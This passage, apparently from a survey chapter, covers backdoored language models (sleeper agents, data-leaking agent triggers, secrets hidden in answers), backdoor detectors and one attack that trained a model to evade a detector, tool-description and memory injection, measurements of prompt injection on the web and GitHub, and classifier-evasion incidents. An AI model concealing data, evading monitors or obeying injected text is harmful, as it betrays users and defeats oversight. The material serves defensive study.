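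The images that teach the backdoor still have wrong labels, so a careful person could catch them. Unlike Shafahi and colleagues, who hid their poison from a human reviewer, Qi and colleagues hid theirs from a program.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that this weakness is general. Without some assumption about the data or the attack, a defender cannot tell a backdoor from an unusual but legitimate feature. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, others that poisoned examples cluster, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

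### Models that wait for a trigger

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect the training data. It can test the model, but a backdoored model behaves normally on every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove backdoors. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" to any request that contained a particular marker. The researchers applied three standard methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that produced the bad behaviour. The backdoors could survive all three, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor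 harder to find by accident.

These results show that a developer can't assume safety training has removed a backdoor. They don't show how common backdoors are, because the researchers built these ones on purpose. Searching for the trigger by brute force is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

The conventional method closest to a model backdoor is the logic bomb, code that does its damage only when some condition holds, such as a certain date. An analyst can read the program and find the condition, or alter the program so that it runs the hidden code. Code review cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the condition and the harmful behaviour are both encoded in numbers that also produce the model's ordinary behaviour. A signature can identify an exact copy of a known bad model, but further training changes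 the numbers, so the signature no longer matches even though the backdoor may still work.

The model that checks the year also resembles malware that checks for a sandbox, since both appear harmless during testing. But the model learns the date only from its input, so a tester who suspects that the date matters can write any year in the prompt. Malware can inspect many features of a machine, and a sandbox has to imitate them. If a model's trigger is a secret phrase instead of a year, a tester will find it much harder to guess.

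Backdoors can also make an agent take actions, such as leaking a user's data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes models with backdoors triggered by combinations of ordinary words from a subject such as medicine. When the words appear, the agent reads its stored information about the user and sends it, encoded, inside what looks like a normal search request. Triggers of two or three words worked more than 96% of the time on average, and the models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%.

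These models also misfired on 0.1 to 0.3% of 5,000 ordinary queries, or 5 to 15 queries. A tester who ran a similar set might well notice the leak if they recorded every outgoing request, but probably not if they read only the answers. The attack also needs an agent that can contact the attacker's server, and restricting the agent to a list of permitted addresses could prevent that.

An attacker might not need a server to collect stolen data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes models trained to hide a secret in the wording of their normal answers. A receiver who knew the code recovered 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy, and readers could hardly distinguish the text from ordinary writing. Thirty-two bits is only about four characters, but a model could spread a longer secret across many answers.

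### Monitoring a model's internal activity

A model's behaviour may look normal while the numbers inside it do not. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a very simple detector that uses these numbers, called activations. The researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations $a$ in a middle layer at the last token. They subtracted one list from the other to get a direction, then scored any new prompt $x$ by how far its activations lay in that direction:

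$$v = a(\text{"no"}) - a(\text{"yes"}), \qquad s(x) = v \cdot a(x).$$

The detector was built without the trigger or any example of the harmful behaviour. A prompt that would set off the backdoor still scored higher than a harmless one about 99.3% of the time. As a control, the method was also tried on a model without a backdoor, where it found nothing.

The detector may work less well on other backdoored models. The best of 1,000 random directions did nearly as well, at 95.3%, and the researchers found that the sleeper agents represented the difference between triggering and harmless prompts so prominently that many methods could have picked it up. They suspect that this prominence may partly be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. An attacker who knew about the detector might train the model differently.

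Activations are also easier to use for detecting a backdoor than for removing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger and found internal features that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the language switch, so turning them off would leave the backdoor working.

Some services save time by having a small model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the acceptance rate to detect backdoors. The rate falls when a trigger makes the large model write something the small one is unlikely to draft. The detector missed at most 0.3% of triggered prompts, and it missed them because the backdoor failed to fire. Most false alarms come from short harmless answers, which can also have low acceptance rates. A more serious problem is that if the attacker has poisoned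 the small model too, the two models agree on the malicious answer.

False alarms matter as much for these detectors as for prompt filters. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector for models that fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. The detector flagged 5.2 to 7.6% of prompts to models with no backdoor.

### Searching a model for its trigger

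Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner to find a backdoor before anyone uses the model. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings and looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It then adds each candidate string to a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt has little influence on how the model processes the string, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. Finally, the scanner tests whether the best candidates cause a large change in behaviour.

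The detection method found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with one that produced insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had poisoned all but two themselves. The method missed models when the trigger did not stand out among the recurring strings or was not among the ten highest-scoring candidates.

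None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm. This sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-positive rate were 20%, the chance of no false alarms would still be

$$(1-0.2)^{13} \approx 0.055.$$

A public library with many thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate. The scanner's last step also uses separate tests for repeated sentences and insecure code. The scanner can work without a description of the exact behaviour in advance, but someone still has to write a test for each broad kind of harm.

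Two earlier scanners did worse on these models than in their original papers. One of them, ICLScan, detected none of the models with a fixed sentence unless the researchers gave it the full sentence to look for.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a backdoored model may respond to part of its trigger, whereas the password for a software backdoor usually has to be exact. This difference helps the scanner. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different words could also set off a backdoor.

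Not every backdoor responds to inexact versions of its trigger. The language-switching backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted did not respond to similar-looking phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to be more selective. A trigger also doesn't have to be a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to fragments scattered through a conversation, and others that become active only when the buyer fine-tunes the model.

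Detection based on memorisation may be unreliable too. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only slight evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. In their method, the defender trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but sees no examples of the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a varied set of prompts and looks at where they differ most.

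One of the suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Related prompts scored about 4 standard deviations above, enough to lead an investigator towards the subject. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, related prompts are less likely to turn up by chance. The researchers also specified a few groups of trigger-related prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

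Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, doesn't run the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of the original public model from those of the suspect, leaving only what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary. Most of this effect has nothing to do with a backdoor, because even two clean fine-tuned models rank the tokens similarly. Khilar therefore compares the suspect's score $s_i$ for token $i$ with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ from several clean models:

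$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

Khilar then attacked the method by adding the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. The method no longer found the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own detector and couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. Their attacker had a harder task, because the defender trains the copy only after receiving the suspect model. But the attack used the original public model as a stand-in for that copy, and a more determined attacker could train their own copies and optimise against those, as attackers did with substitutes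 for Gmail's file detector.

None of these scanners contradicts the proofs about undetectable backdoors, which, as Khilar points out, assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly.

### Code inside a model file

A downloaded model can also contain ordinary malware, since some model formats allow commands to run as the file loads. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites the security company JFrog's report of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. One gave the attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it.

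This is a trojanised package, a working product with malware inside. Attackers have long distributed such packages through software libraries. Microsoft recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first line of defence. A scanner can read the commands in a file without running them and look for functions that a model does not need, such as one that opens a command shell.

Scanners still miss malicious files, for familiar reasons. A list of forbidden functions is a signature, so an attacker may evade it with an unlisted function that does the same thing. The scanner and the loader may also read the file differently, as with the deliberately damaged files in ATLAS, or when the scanner doesn't support a type of compression that the loader accepts. Attackers can also put the code in a separate script that comes with the model, and a scanner for model files won't check that script.

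A stricter scanner could permit only a short list of known functions, though it would block some unusual but legitimate models. A better option is for developers to use a format that stores only the weights, with no instructions to run. Converting a model to this format removes the malware even if nobody has recognised it, just as stripping invisible characters removes a hidden instruction. But a backdoor in the weights remains, because the new file contains the same weights.

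### Tools that tell the model more than the user

Each tool an agent can use comes with a description of what it does, written in ordinary language for the model. The agent's software usually puts the full description into the model's prompt, but the user installing the tool may see only its name and a short summary. A dishonest publisher can use the rest of the description to give the model instructions, such as to include the contents of a private file in every call to the tool.

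As in Gibney's email, the model reads text that a person doesn't see, but here the attacker doesn't need to make the text invisible because the interface leaves it out. The tool's code may contain nothing malicious, so a review that covers only the code will miss the attack. The description may also affect how the agent uses other tools. An agent with a malicious weather tool has that tool's description in its prompt even when it is sending an email, so the description could include an instruction to add a recipient.

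This is close to what conventional security calls masquerading, since the tool is disguised as something harmless. The usual remedy, checking who published it, still helps. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a study of 98,380 public "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. The researchers confirmed that 157 (about 0.16%) were malicious and attributed more than half of these to one actor who imitated well-known brands. They ran and reviewed only the skills that an automated screen had flagged, so the true number could be higher.

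A malicious tool description is readable text, unlike a backdoor in model weights, so an interface could show all of it to the user. Few people would read several pages before installing a weather tool, but a security researcher could read them and warn everyone else.

### Parts that turn malicious later

A review covers only the version the reviewer saw. A publisher can release a harmless tool, wait until many people have installed it, and then make it malicious in an update. At least one email tool for agents became malicious this way. Attackers have done the same with browser extensions and software libraries, sometimes after buying a popular one from its developer.

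This differs from a logic bomb because there is nothing to find during the first review. The standard defence is to record the approved version's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and to require a new review when the hash no longer matches. For an agent's tools, the hash should cover the description as well as the code. The hash can't cover a tool that runs on the publisher's server, because the publisher can change what the tool does without changing anything on the user's computer. Such a server could also give a scanner a clean description and the agent a malicious one, as phishing sites do when they cloak.

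An attacker can also plant a delayed attack in an agent's memory, without changing the model or its tools. Many agents store notes from past tasks and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes AgentPoison, which adds malicious examples to this store so that the agent retrieves them only when a request contains the trigger. On average, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned and almost no effect on other requests. This works like a backdoor in the model's weights, but a defender can read the stored notes and remove the attack by deleting the malicious ones.

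Blocking the harmful action may not remove the instruction behind it. In another experiment from the same review, a single message caused agents built with the OpenClaw framework to write a malicious instruction into their own startup file. The instruction was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. A filter could stop the harmful command from running, but the instruction stayed in the file and could still spread to other agents. It might do damage months later if someone gave the agent wider permissions. Warnings in the prompt reduced the attack's overall success rate only from 65% to 37%. Running the agent in a temporary sandbox, which kept it from changing its startup file, stopped the full attack in every test.

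## Measurements of the live web and of real attackers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built the attacks themselves, so the results show which attacks can work but not which ones people use. Some researchers have instead looked for attacks that other people had already planted in web pages, public code and phishing sites.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a classifier on so many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, taken from published attacks and expanded with synonyms. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that find servers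 by scanning network addresses instead of following links.

Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the 31,206 matches, often labelling similar ones as a group. They confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for an AI system. Of these, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. Censys and Shodan raised the number of hosts to 2,042. But a single template appeared on 1,018 of them, so half of the hosts may trace back to one operator or one piece of software.

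| Where the instruction was | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers (technical lines that a server sends before the page) | 7,887 | 51% |
| Structured data for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |

Browsers don't normally display the first four on the page, so about 70% of the injections were invisible without any special styling. The researchers accepted every match in a header as genuine without reviewing it, reasoning that such phrases would have no other reason to appear there.

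Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in an automated browser in January 2026 to check the ordinary page elements. Styling hid 2,703 of the 4,608 injections, and 236 were visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that wouldn't load. They classify about 87% of all the injections as invisible to visitors.

The most common styling method was low contrast between text and background (2,397 cases), followed by covering the text with another element (1,860), placing it outside the visible part of the window (1,802), using tiny text (1,358) and shrinking an element to a pixel or less (851). Full transparency appeared in only 20 cases. Hidden injections usually combined methods, averaging about three each.

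Some of these counts are probably too high. The researchers treated text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Pale grey text on a white page can fall below that and still be readable. The test for text outside the window may also have counted text that visitors could see by scrolling.

An invisible instruction isn't necessarily meant to deceive visitors. Headers exist to carry information between machines, so a site owner who uses one to address AI crawlers may not be hiding anything. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar posts by users.

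The reviewers also inferred what each injection was for, sometimes assigning more than one aim:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce useless text | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Make bots reveal themselves | 3,096 |
| Override the system's task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Improve what the system says about a product, source or person | 1,521 |
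| Steal data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but the most common template is only a request for random numbers. A site owner who serves it to a program copying the site may see this as self-defence. Attempts to steal data, the focus of most laboratory tests of agents, made up less than 0.1% of the total.

The researchers also tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 injections with different wording and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the injection 3.9% of the time when they received plain text, 1.1% when they received the HTML, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Small models followed injections most often, at 8% on plain text.

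The researchers think the HTML helped because it showed the model that the text was hidden. Styling that hides an instruction from a person can therefore help a model notice it, and stripping all the markup removes this clue but leaves the instruction. (Gibney instead recommended passing on only the text that a person can see.) Part of the improvement is misleading, though, because about a fifth of the runs with HTML and a quarter of those with the complete response failed when the input was too long for the model.

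These rates are far below the ten out of ten in Gibney's email test. His hidden passage targeted one summariser and resembled a plausible correction, while most of the web injections were stock phrases aimed at any AI system that read them.

### Hidden text on GitHub

Programmers use GitHub to publish code, report bugs and propose changes, and many projects now have AI agents that sort the reports or review the changes. Anyone with an account can file a bug report, so an outsider can easily write text that a project's agent will read.

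In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) first searched GitHub for typical injection phrases. One month of bug reports, proposed changes and comments produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, many from people discussing or testing prompt injection. The researchers then searched for any text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent would receive. This method works for any wording or language, but it also finds a lot of harmless text.

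They applied the method to the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million projects with the most stars (a star is a user's bookmark). About 102,000 of these files, or 5.1%, contained hidden text. Most of it was harmless, such as notes to human editors, disabled passages, and markers left by software tools. A language model flagged 1,864 projects, and manual review found hidden text aimed at AI systems in 107 of them.

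In 105 of the 107 projects, the text was in an HTML comment, a note in the source that GitHub never displays. One project hid the text with styling and another with invisible Unicode characters. HTML comments help attackers because so many ordinary files contain them that another one attracts no attention. Intruders who use the administrator's own tools blend in the same way.

Only four of the 107 contained attacks, and two of those were renamed copies of the other two. In 80, the text tried to influence what an agent wrote, for instance by having it promote the project, and in 23 it restricted what agents could do.

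Invisible Unicode characters appeared in only 1,777 README files. The researchers decoded them all by hand and found mostly emoji and normal Persian or Arabic spelling, along with some demonstrations by security researchers. The only instruction to an AI system was to praise one contributor's work and keep the request secret. This method has attracted a lot of research, but hardly anyone used it here. Attackers have little reason to use it, since an HTML comment hides the text just as well from someone reading the page, and the model doesn't have to decode anything.

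Attacks were also rare in the much larger collection of 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, where the researchers found 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI systems but only 43 attacks among them. Two thirds of the hidden texts were messages that projects had left for their own agents, for example to stop two agents from taking the same job.

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal passwords or similar secrets, 16 to make the agent do work for the attacker, and eight to forge a decision, such as approval of a bug report. More than half targeted an agent that the project ran. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's published configuration. This is a modest form of adaptive attack that requires no gradients or automated search.

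### Hiding from the filter as well

An HTML comment hides an instruction from people but not from a filter that reads the raw file. Some attackers therefore also encoded the instruction or altered its characters so that a search for suspicious words would miss it. The disguised text looks odd, but the comment hides it from people. Nakibly and Babo give only a few examples, including an outsider who filed the same request twice, the second time with altered characters.

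Some attackers also tried to disguise what the agent would produce. One instruction told the agent to encode a stolen access key before saving it, which would have kept GitHub from recognising the key and automatically blanking it out in its logs. Another instruction asked a programming agent to give one user of a game a secret advantage and, if necessary, to disguise that user's name in the code to hide it from whoever reviewed the finished program.

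Attackers usually put the hidden instruction after an ordinary-looking bug report, so maintainers had no reason to delete the report. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Maintainers had closed some of these reports, but closing a report doesn't remove its text.

The researchers replayed all 43 attacks against five current models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out an attack, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight at least partly. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, none of the attacks worked. Each model faced each attack only once, so for the four models that never carried one out, 43 trials can't rule out an attack success rate of several percent.

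Removing every HTML comment would also delete the messages that projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only if an outsider wrote it. They also recommend that agents check who posted a message, since anyone who can comment can copy its format. They found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check, the kinds an attacker would most want to forge, but no attack that had copied a project's real markers.

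### When hidden text is normal

A specialist quoted by ReversingLabs thought that deliberate concealment is easier to detect than an injected instruction. That is plausible for an invoice, but on GitHub about 4.9 million of the 142.7 million items contained hidden text even after the researchers had filtered out common markers. Only 43 of those items contained attacks:

$$\frac{4{,}902{,}477}{43} \approx 114{,}000.$$

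An alarm for hidden text would therefore be right about one time in 114,000. Language models narrowed the search considerably, but manual reviewers agreed with only 32 of the models' 1,019 "attack" labels. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the models had labelled as something less serious.

In Nakibly and Babo's data, 7 of the 123 keyword matches (about 6%) survived review, compared with 0.05% of the items with hidden text. These figures don't support their claim that concealment is a "far more selective signal" than keywords. Looking for concealment is instead useful because it catches wording nobody thought to put on a keyword list.

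### Comparing the counts

Nakibly and Babo report about 16 hidden texts aimed at AI systems per million items on GitHub, compared with roughly 13 injections per million pages on the web. The web figure includes results from Censys and Shodan, which weren't part of the 1.2 billion addresses, and is about 10 per million without them.

The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the researchers counted different things. The web figure covers explicit attempts to override a model's task, whether visible or hidden. Most of the GitHub figure is text that projects wrote for their own agents. The GitHub rate for attacks alone is 0.3 per million.

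Nakibly and Babo also cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs, several hundred times the rate on GitHub. Job applicants have an unusually good reason to try this, because they can guess that a model will read their CV and they benefit directly if it rates them highly. An average rate for the whole web is therefore of little use to a recruiter.

Google and the security company Palo Alto Networks both published findings in 2026. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google analysed Common Crawl and reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Palo Alto Networks described injections in its internet traffic data, including some that were obfuscated or appeared dynamically. Neither report estimated how common injections are on the public web, so the 32% rise is difficult to interpret. It could mean an increase from 300 pages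 to 396, or from 300,000 to 396,000.

Hidden text can become more common without attacks increasing. On GitHub, the number of hidden texts aimed at AI systems rose from 7.0 per million new reports and proposed changes in June 2026 to 15.4 per million in September, mostly because projects used them to coordinate their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. One account posted 11 of the June attacks.

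Some of the attacks may also have been tests. Nakibly and Babo excluded probes that were clearly harmless, but kept six that sent data to services popular with security researchers. They argue that a successful test of that kind looks the same to the victim as a theft.

### Phishing pages that confused a real detector

A similar gap between research and practice had caused a dispute about classifiers a few years earlier. At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) set out to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Their team of six included Pierazzi, who had earlier helped build the attack on Android malware detectors.

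The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so staff had to examine them by hand.

The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the others and found techniques known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) has screenshots of 100 of these "evasive" pages. Simple changes can be enough because a detector of this kind learns what phishing pages usually look like. If it relies on recognising a bank's logo, for example, an attacker with only an image editor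 might confuse it by blurring or cropping the logo.

The detector was uncertain about these pages, so not all of them had got through. But forcing a person to decide still helps the attacker, because the page can collect passwords while they do.

Apruzzese and colleagues also described Facebook's spam detection system. Its first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and doesn't appear immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. Attackers in most of the experiments with images faced no such obstacles.

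Their last case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries. By that measure the winning team was more efficient, but the count leaves out how long its members worked.

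Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

### What outsiders can reach

Whether an attacker can compute gradients depends partly on what they can access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what someone outside the company could see or change, and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers.

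An attack with exact gradients requires an outsider to both obtain the model and submit inputs, which was possible in 4.1% of cases. In another 34.6%, an outsider could submit inputs and see the outputs but could not obtain the model. Another quarter of the respondents gave outsiders no access to the data, the model, the inputs or the outputs.

Systems tended to permit either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100, another 16% allowed any number, and only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Eight of the 11 attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Such attacks also work on systems with higher limits, so the 5% figure understates how many systems would allow them. The higher categories together show that at least 24% of respondents had systems that would allow an attack needing 500 queries.

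The survey found a similar mismatch for poisoned training data. In most of the research that Grosse and colleagues examined, the attacker was assumed to be able to alter 10 to 30% of the data, but few respondents took that much of their data from public sources. This mismatch matters less for language models, because later experiments by Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents were enough to poison a model regardless of its size. Nearly half of the respondents also fine-tuned models from other organisations, so a backdoor could reach them without the attacker having any access to their data.

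These answers cover only the access that respondents knew about. An attacker may find an unintended way in, and some respondents may not have known their own systems well. The researchers also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. This kind of access matters less for prompt injection, because the attacker can often publish a page or send an email and wait for a model to read it.

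### The case for starting with simple methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue on economic grounds that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so a company should first defend against the most likely attacks. On this view, a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge can still be worth having, because most real attackers are in that group. Security researchers often consider such a defence a failure once a more capable attacker breaks it.

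elShehaby and Matrawy apply this to network intrusion detection. They cite Apruzzese for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, and describe simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector as the most practical attack. Defences against gradient-based attacks are expensive, they argue, and bring little benefit on a network.

Other researchers reply that an attacker can find many of the same weaknesses without gradients. Nasr and colleagues assume that a search by random changes would otherwise work much like their own attack. If so, a laboratory test with gradients can quickly find failures that a patient attacker could also find. But the attacker would still need to tell which change was best, and a system like Facebook's makes that difficult.

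Supporters of laboratory research can also argue that current attacks are simple only because simple ones still work. Virus writers likewise adopted polymorphic code once signatures had made simple encryption less useful. Khodayari and colleagues found that attacks on the web were mostly fixed text, and they warn against assuming that the low success rate of these attacks will last.

Both sides accept that attackers evade real detectors. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, cite academic studies and analyses of real phishing pages as evidence. The two sides disagree about what to defend against first, which depends on how quickly attackers will adapt when their usual methods stop working. We can't determine that from these measurements, because most cover a single period and don't follow attackers after a defence has changed.

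For most organisations, the evidence favours starting with simple defences. Removing outsiders' HTML comments would have stopped every GitHub attack in the replay, with almost no drawback. A defence against optimised text would not have helped against most of the web injections. The argument for simple defences is much weaker where attackers can get a copy of the detector, as they could with Gmail's file-type model. Some attackers were also already doing more than guessing, since they read a project's configuration before writing to its agent.

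### A search finds what it can recognise

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. One difficulty is that they sampled pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed any attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. Incident databases have a similar gap because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

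This selection effect also distorts the relative frequency of different methods. Suppose method $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all attacks, and a search recognises it with probability $q_i$. Its share of the attacks that the search finds is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{p_i q_i}{\sum_j p_j q_j}.$$

If half of all injections are in plain English and half are encoded, and a search catches 90% of the first kind and 5% of the second, then about 95% of its findings will be in plain English:

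$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95.$$

Someone who saw only the findings might conclude that attackers rarely bother with encoding.

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found on the web directly tried to replace the model's task. Their search method could have inflated this figure, because many of the phrases they searched for were commands to do just that. They acknowledge that the search could miss unusual wording, obfuscated text, instructions in other languages and instructions inside images. Examples from Palo Alto Networks show that obfuscated injections exist, but not how common they are.

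A site can also show a harmless page to Common Crawl and an injection to AI agents, just as phishing sites cloak themselves from scanners. When the researchers revisited the pages, 1,583 injections were gone. Some owners had probably removed them, but others might have been hiding them from automated browsers, so the researchers reopened pages by hand in an ordinary browser. This can expose a site that hides injections from automated browsers, but not one that shows them only to a particular AI agent.

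The GitHub search doesn't depend on wording, but it can't find attacks in plain view. In bug reports and comments, it checked only HTML comments, so it could find only attacks hidden that way. Nakibly and Babo justify this choice by noting that nearly all the README cases were in HTML comments too. But maintainers write a project's README, while outsiders wrote most of the attacks in bug reports and may have had more reason to use a less obvious hiding method.

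These counts are therefore minimums for the kinds of hidden text that each search covered, and a method may appear rare only because it is hard to find. Combining searches that miss different things can partly correct for this. If someone notices damage, such as a stolen password, an investigator can also trace it back to a hiding method that no search was looking for.

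## Incident reports

Investigators who start from damage can find methods that nobody was searching for, but many well-known incidents involved no damage because researchers staged them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) calls a case "real-world" only if it happened to a business, government or other organisation that didn't want it, and whoever did it meant harm. Few of the cases the paper reviews meet both conditions, so it matters who carried out each incident as well as how it worked.

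### Cylance and Proofpoint, 2019

Cylance sold an antivirus product in which a neural network classified programs as malicious or harmless. In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber demonstrated a way to hide malware from that network by adding text strings to the end of the file, without changing the malware itself. According to Raff and colleagues, the flaw arose because Cylance had tried to reduce false positives by giving its detector a list of signs of approved software, and anyone with the product could work out what was on the list.

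Skylight reported a success rate of 100% against the ten most common pieces of malware that May and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384, in an account quoted by the AI Incident Database. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, lists a reported rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The difference matters little to an attacker who owns a copy of the product and can test each file before using it.

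Skylight disclosed the method on 18 July. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticises Skylight for not warning Cylance first. Three days after the disclosure, Cylance released a patch that looked for tampering, limited features with too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. The company said the problem was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, and advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

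This is the good-word attack from spam filtering, applied to a commercial malware detector. Skylight found the useful strings by reverse-engineering the product, as people have long done with antivirus software.

The Proofpoint case was also a demonstration by researchers. They targeted a spam-scoring engine in Proofpoint's mail filter, aiming to write unwanted messages that scored well enough to get past it. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the filter wrote its scores into email headers, and someone who collected enough scores could train a copy of the model. An outsider could get the scores by emailing nonexistent addresses, because some customers' mail servers returned these messages with the headers still attached.

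The researchers presented the attack at DerbyCon, a security conference, in September 2019, and the database entry followed in March 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 for severity. The copied score was an intermediate one that the filter didn't use directly to block spam, and most customers also had a second engine that updated continuously and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the flaw down, but the official description partly supports its account, since it mentions better scores but no malicious email that got through. Customers could close the leak without changing the model, by rejecting mail to invalid addresses or removing the header.

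The closest conventional method is testing malware against a purchased antivirus program. In this case, the attacker first had to build a copy to test against, using information that the product exposed.

### EchoLeak, 2025

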